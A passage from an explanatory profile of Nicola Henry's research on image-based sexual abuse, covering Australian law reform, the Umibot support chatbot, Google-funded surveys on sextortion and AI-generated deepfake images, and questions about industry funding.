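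For the British part of the project, *Shattering Lives and Myths* (McGlynn, 2019) drew on 2018 interviews with 25 victim-survivors and more than 25 police officers, lawyers, policy-makers and others. McGlynn and colleagues named control and misogyny as the perpetrators' motives. They used the phrase "social rupture" for the way some people's lives had split into before and after the abuse, which a tick-box survey would probably miss.

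### The eSafety Commissioner and law reform

Henry's influence is easiest to trace at the eSafety Commissioner. The regulator commissioned the 2017 survey and two other studies to help it design its image-based abuse portal. The eSafety Commissioner's *Image based abuse qualitative research summary* (2017) describes the other two: 38 interviews with female victims and frontline workers, and a study of the places online where people trade the images. The regulator's summary of the survey cites the 2017 report by Henry, Powell and Flynn. RMIT says Henry and her colleagues later contributed to a national advertising campaign on how to get images removed and collect evidence.

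RMIT goes further, saying that her work "led to significant legislative reform in Australia and internationally". It lists a presentation to the British Parliament in 2019, advice to the Law Commission's inquiry in 2021–22, and feedback on a bill in New Zealand, which changed its law in 2021. This is good evidence that lawmakers consulted her, but RMIT does not identify a clause in any of the laws, or a passage in a parliamentary or Law Commission report, that came from her research.

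In Australia, several reforms were under way before Henry's main findings appeared. Victoria had already made it a crime to share intimate images maliciously, with a maximum sentence of two years, or to threaten to do so, with a maximum of one year, as SBS News reported when the law took effect. South Australia legislated in 2015. A federal Senate inquiry was taking submissions by that December, and the government had promised civil penalties before Henry, Powell and Flynn published their report in May 2017.

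The case for her influence is stronger after that date. The report recommended a specific federal offence and consistent laws across the states. Australia has since introduced the federal offence, and every state and territory except Tasmania has passed its own. The team had also given politicians a useful finding, that 80% of Australians wanted sharing to be a crime. Still, women's legal services and other academics were campaigning for much the same changes, and in Britain McGlynn and Rackley had been advising lawmakers since 2015. Henry seems to have contributed to the new laws, but the public evidence does not support the claim that her work "led to" them.

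Tasmania is catching up on laws against image-based abuse. In July 2026 the Tasmanian Government (2026) promised legislation that would include deepfakes, and said it would release a draft bill for consultation by the end of the year. Pulse Tasmania's *Tasmania to crack down on revenge porn, deepfakes and digital tracking* reports that threatening to share an image will be a crime, as well as sharing one. In a statement of 4 September, the government said the laws were still being drafted. Until they pass, Tasmanians have to rely on federal offences, more general state crimes such as stalking and blackmail, and the eSafety Commissioner's power to have images removed.

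## Digital tools and AI-generated images

Many of the victim-survivors Henry interviewed did not know that anyone could help them. In her ARC Future Fellowship project, she asked what digital tools could do about that, and how much responsibility online platforms bear for the abuse.

### The Future Fellowship project

ANROWS's *Detecting, preventing and responding to image-based abuse* sets out the plan in six phases. (Australia's governments set up ANROWS to research violence against women.) Henry would first study how perpetrators behave on websites that host non-consensual images, then review the main platforms' tools and policies. Interviews would follow with people who work on remedies and with victim-survivors who had looked for help. An online survey would ask other victim-survivors about the law, requests to remove images, and support services. The last phase was to build a chatbot.

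ANROWS lists the grant as A$1,134,092, while *ARC Future Fellowships* lists it as A$1,081,692. Neither public record explains the difference, so "about A$1.1 million" is the safest description.

RMIT's *Detecting, preventing and responding to image-based sexual abuse* lists the limits of national laws and "the unprecedented power of technology companies" among the project's subjects. Henry was still working on the project when one of those companies began funding her research.

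### Umibot

Henry knew of Hello Cass, an Australian chatbot for people who had experienced sexual or domestic violence, and thought something similar might work for image-based abuse. She created Umibot with Alice Witt, then a research fellow at RMIT and later a law lecturer at Deakin University. Tundra, a Melbourne digital agency, did the technical work, and Umibot went online in late 2022.

*A 'design justice' approach to developing digital tools for addressing gender-based violence* (Henry, Witt and Vasil, 2024) gives the fullest account of Umibot, which is for victim-survivors, bystanders and, to a lesser extent, perpetrators. Users must first answer two questions. They choose whether they want help for themselves, want help for someone else, or are worried about something they have done. They also say whether the incident happened before or after the age of 18, because the law and support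 services differ for children.

After that, users can press buttons such as "Collect evidence" or "Report to a platform". Victim-survivors can also type a question. Amazon Lex, the AI language-processing software behind Umibot, compares the question with thousands of sample phrases that the team entered by hand, and matches it to one of 260 topics. The user then gets an answer that the team wrote in advance.

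This can fail when a user phrases a question in an unexpected way, and Umibot then asks them to reword it. That would be a bad response to someone in danger, so phrases such as "my husband scares me" always bring up a sympathetic message and a list of support services. Bystanders and perpetrators can only use the buttons, because the team had limited resources and wanted close control over what perpetrators read, to avoid condoning their actions.

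Umibot doesn't present the police as the first or only option. It also offers advice to people who feel that officers did not take them seriously.

Henry and colleagues decided against a generative chatbot, which composes its own answers, because it might go "rogue" by learning harmful content from some users and repeating it to others. Some early chatbots did this, but models like ChatGPT don't normally retrain themselves during a conversation. Accuracy is a better reason, which the team also gives when explaining why experts should write the content. Generative models sometimes make things up, and a wrong answer about the law could harm someone in distress. The drawback is that people have to write and update more than 500 pages of material by hand.

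In Science Meets Business' *New chatbot goes online to fight image-based abuse*, Henry called Umibot the first chatbot dedicated to victim-survivors of image-based abuse. Maeng and Lee's *Designing and Evaluating a Chatbot for Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* describes an earlier one built by two researchers at Seoul National University. Henry and her co-authors later acknowledged the Korean chatbot but noted that the public could not use it, so Umibot was probably the first available to the public.

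There is much less evidence on whether Umibot helps people. By the time of the 2024 paper, it had held about 3,380 conversations with 2,600 people, so most had used it only once. Users came from more than 60 countries, but its legal information covers only Australia. The team was still interviewing victim-survivors about it and running a user survey, and does not appear to have published the results of either. Umibot keeps no record of conversations, which protects users' privacy but prevents the team from checking where its answers went wrong.

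It is unclear whether Umibot still runs. The grant that paid for it ended in March 2025. Henry's ANZMH biography describes it in the present tense, and her slides for a February 2026 talk, *AI Tech Abuse* (2026), present a chatbot with the same aim and users under the heading "Fighting AI with AI". The slides' text does not name the chatbot, and neither source proves that Umibot is online.

Tools like this often close. Hello Cass is no longer available, and the survivors' charity Chayn took down its chatbot in 2020 after a three-year pilot, according to Hussain and Spencer, who work there. Henry and her co-authors suspect many such chatbots closed because they cost too much to maintain.

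### The ten-country survey

Google funded Henry's next big survey. She and Rebecca Umbach, a Google researcher with a doctorate in criminology, questioned more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in North and Central America, Europe, Asia and Australia.

RMIT's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* reports that 14.5% of respondents had experienced sextortion and 4.8% admitted to committing it. The most common perpetrator was a current or former partner.

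Men reported slightly more sextortion than women. Henry told The New Daily (2024) that the gap was wider in Australia, where 18.8% of men and 13.1% of women reported it. She suggested that this may be because financial scammers target young men. They trick a man into sending an intimate image, or convince him they can prove he visits pornographic sites, and then demand money. This can be only part of the explanation, because men were also more likely than women to name a colleague or carer as the perpetrator.

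The survey also found that 85.2% of the people who admitted to sextortion had been victims of it. Henry suggests that some were retaliating. Another possibility is that some respondents weren't answering seriously. When only one person in twenty admits to something, a few people ticking boxes at random can make up a sizeable share of the "perpetrators", and they will often tick the "victim" box as well.

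This is harder to dismiss because RMIT reports that 19.1% of South Korean women were victims and 15.2% were both victims and perpetrators. That would mean about four in five of the women who had been threatened had also threatened someone else. Either the university made a mistake or something was wrong with the answers.

In 2026, Policing Insight published an article by Henry, Alana Ray and Gemma Stevens on sextortion, which mentions a new eSafety campaign aimed mainly at men. The article's figures of 14.5% and 4.8% come from this same survey, so they are not evidence of a recent rise.

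The survey also produced Henry's first figures on deepfakes. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that 2.2% of respondents had been victims and 1.8% had been perpetrators. People in countries with specific laws still reported this abuse, and the researchers took this as a sign that the laws do not deter it well enough. That doesn't follow, because a law could prevent half of the abuse and a survey would still find the other half. To know whether a law worked, one would need the rates before and after it passed.

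### AI-generated abuse in three countries

Google's second grant to Henry was for a study solely of AI-generated images. In her February 2026 talk, she described three types of tool. "Nudify" apps digitally remove the clothing from a person in an ordinary photograph. Deepfake generators put a real person's face or voice into other material. Generative AI makes a new image from a written prompt or a reference picture. None of these tools needs a real nude photograph, so the advice not to take nude selfies, which was always unfair, no longer protects people.

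The survey had 7,231 respondents, about 2,400 each in Australia, Britain and the United States. The market research company Sago recruited them from its online panels. The researchers chose these countries because of evidence that people there often visit deepfake pornography sites, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

About 7% of respondents said someone had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated intimate image of them since they turned 18. Australia had the highest rate, at 7.7%. The abuse was more common among younger people, people with disabilities and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026).

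Xinhua reports that 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women had experienced it. About half the sample were women, so these percentages represent roughly 370 men and 140 women. The number of women is small, especially when divided among three countries.

Almost 87% of the victim-survivors reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Women had worse reactions, including more fear for their safety and more harm to their mental and physical health.

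*Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. People judge women more harshly than men for being sexual, so a fake image can get a woman shamed and shut out even though she did nothing. The paper's claim that men face nothing equivalent goes too far. Even if every woman in Henry's study who had experienced the abuse reported an effect, about four in five of the men who had experienced it must have too. A gay man outed by a fake image may also lose his reputation or his family.

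The 7% is about three times the 2.2% in the earlier survey, but the two surveys differed in scope. The first covered ten countries and asked about deepfakes as part of a longer questionnaire on image-based abuse, while the second covered three countries with high deepfake traffic and asked only about deepfakes. The tools have become easier to use and some of the increase is probably real, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers.

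### Perpetrators and viewers

In *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026) used the same respondents to study the people who make, share and watch these images. Hedrih (2026) summarises the results in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. About 230 respondents (3.2%) admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share such an image. The target was most often a current or former sexual partner.

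Those who created images mostly said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who shared them usually called it fun or a joke. But 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of creators and 20% of sharers said they did it for money. People who admit to abuse in a survey have reason to choose the most innocent explanation, so the share who meant harm may well be higher.

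Far more people, 18% of all respondents, had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, including 29% of men and 8% of women. Most gave curiosity as the reason. Men were more likely to feel amused or aroused, while women were more likely to feel sorry for the person shown or disgusted with whoever made the image.

### Why more men than women reported abuse

The result for victims is surprising because it contradicts most other research. *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) cites several studies in which women experienced more technology-facilitated sexual violence than men.

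Scammers may explain part of the gap. Blackmailers used to need a real image, but Umbach, Henry and Shelby point out in *AI-Generated Image-Based Sexual Abuse* that blackmailers can now make a fake one. If they mostly target men, more men will be victims. The perpetrators' answers partly fit this, since 56% of those who shared an image had shared one of a man and 41% one of a woman. But partners were the most common targets, so scams can't account for the whole gap.

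Henry told The Queenslander that the true scale may be greater because some victims don't know that they are victims. A person who gets a blackmail message knows about it at once, but someone whose colleague put their holiday photograph through a nudify app may never find out. If threats make up more of the abuse of men, and secretly made images more of the abuse of women, the survey will undercount women.

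Researchers who count deepfake pornography online find that most of it shows women, but Umbach, Henry and Shelby note that these researchers miss images that someone made and never shared widely.

The word "abuse" may also cover very different experiences. A man whose friends put his head on a naked bodybuilder and shared the image in a group chat could truthfully answer yes, as could a woman whose former husband sent a fake sex video of her to her employer, and both would count equally in the 7%. This would help to explain why men reported more incidents while women reported worse ones.

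The panel may also have skewed the results. Men, younger people and people with disabilities reported higher rates of being abused, abusing others and viewing the images. These differences could be real, or some groups may have answered carelessly more often. Henry's earlier work gives some reason for suspicion, since men's and women's results were much more alike in her commercial panels than in her more representative 2017 survey.

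Men clearly experience this abuse, and services that assume every victim is a woman will fail them. The ratio of nearly three to one is much less certain. A survey with a random sample could test it, especially if it separated threats from secret images and recorded how each person found out.

### Public attitudes

*‘It’s still abuse’* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), a third paper from the same survey, reports how respondents judged a person's actions in short fictional cases. The researchers varied who was in the image and what the person did with it, which shows what people's judgements depend on better than a general question would.

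Most respondents strongly condemned the abuse, although few knew much about the technology. They found making an image of a partner less acceptable than making one of a celebrity, and distributing an image less acceptable than keeping it for private use.

Henry's definition of image-based abuse doesn't distinguish between shared and unshared images, or between celebrities and other people. The public is understandably more lenient about unshared images, since an image that stays on one phone can't lead to anyone losing a job. But images don't always stay there, and the person pictured has no way to check. The public's leniency about images of celebrities is also a problem, because deepfake sites mostly feature famous women.

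Beyond technical fixes and punishment, Henry and her co-authors recommend better education about sex and technology, ethical rules for handling data, and restorative justice, in which the person responsible acknowledges the harm and tries to repair it.

### What Henry wants from technology companies

Henry thinks technology companies should prevent AI-generated abuse instead of removing images afterwards. In November 2026 she told The Queenslander that Australia's proposed digital duty of care, then before the federal Senate, was a chance to require online services "to prevent foreseeable harm". The duty would oblige companies to look for risks in their own products and reduce them.

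This demand goes further than the eSafety Commissioner's removal scheme, under which a victim-survivor has to discover the image before anyone can act. By then other people may have copies.

Umbach, Henry and Shelby suggested in their paper that, as preventive measures, companies could limit their tools' ability to make nude images, warn users about the harm and the legal penalties, and add watermarks that identify an image as synthetic. A watermark would do little to help the victim, since a fake image can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

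The three researchers also acknowledged that a determined user can switch to a tool with fewer safeguards or open-source software. Nudify apps are the hardest case because making these images is their only purpose, and their owners won't stop voluntarily. A duty of care would have to cover the search engines, app stores and advertisers that bring them customers.

### Google's part in the research

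Google paid for both surveys, and its employees helped with the research. The company has a stake in what people conclude about who should prevent this abuse, because it runs a search engine and an app store and makes AI image generators. Umbach co-wrote papers from both surveys. Renee Shelby, listed at Google Research in a workshop paper with Umbach and Henry, also co-wrote the perpetration study.

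RMIT called the money for the first survey "a generous donation", which makes Google sound more distant than it was.

There is little sign that industry funding affected the results. A company hoping to play down the problem would not want headlines about one adult in 15, or a lead researcher who uses them to argue for regulation.

The source of funding is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. RMIT's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists the project's aims as studying public attitudes, how common the abuse is, how people use AI to commit it, and what tools might help. These aims do not include examining Google's own products, whereas Henry's publicly funded fellowship included a review of what the major platforms were doing.

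The remedies in the 2024 sextortion release also suited Google. Henry put education "first and foremost", followed by support services and training for frontline workers. Umbach, rather than Henry, said that technology companies share responsibility with regulators. By November 2026 Henry was putting the companies' responsibility first, so the funding evidently didn't stop her.

There is a good case for the arrangement. Surveys of 16,000 people in ten countries are expensive, and before these two there was hardly any evidence on how many adults had experienced deepfake abuse. Working with an insider can also help change a company's practices. According to the workshop paper, Umbach's research contributed to changes at Google that made it easier for victim-survivors to report images. Henry said of the first project that "we cannot address this problem unless we work together".

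Henry and her co-authors have been open about the connection to Google. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) lists Umbach's Google affiliation under the title. RMIT University names Google as the funder on its project page, and Henry's RMIT profile also mentions the connection. The public may still miss it, because The Queenslander reported the funding but Xinhua and Hedrih did not.

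An affiliation shows who employs an author, but not who chose the research questions or whether Google could delay a paper. RMIT doesn't explain this on its public pages about the two projects either. If Google had no such power, RMIT could easily say so, and the research would be easier to trust.
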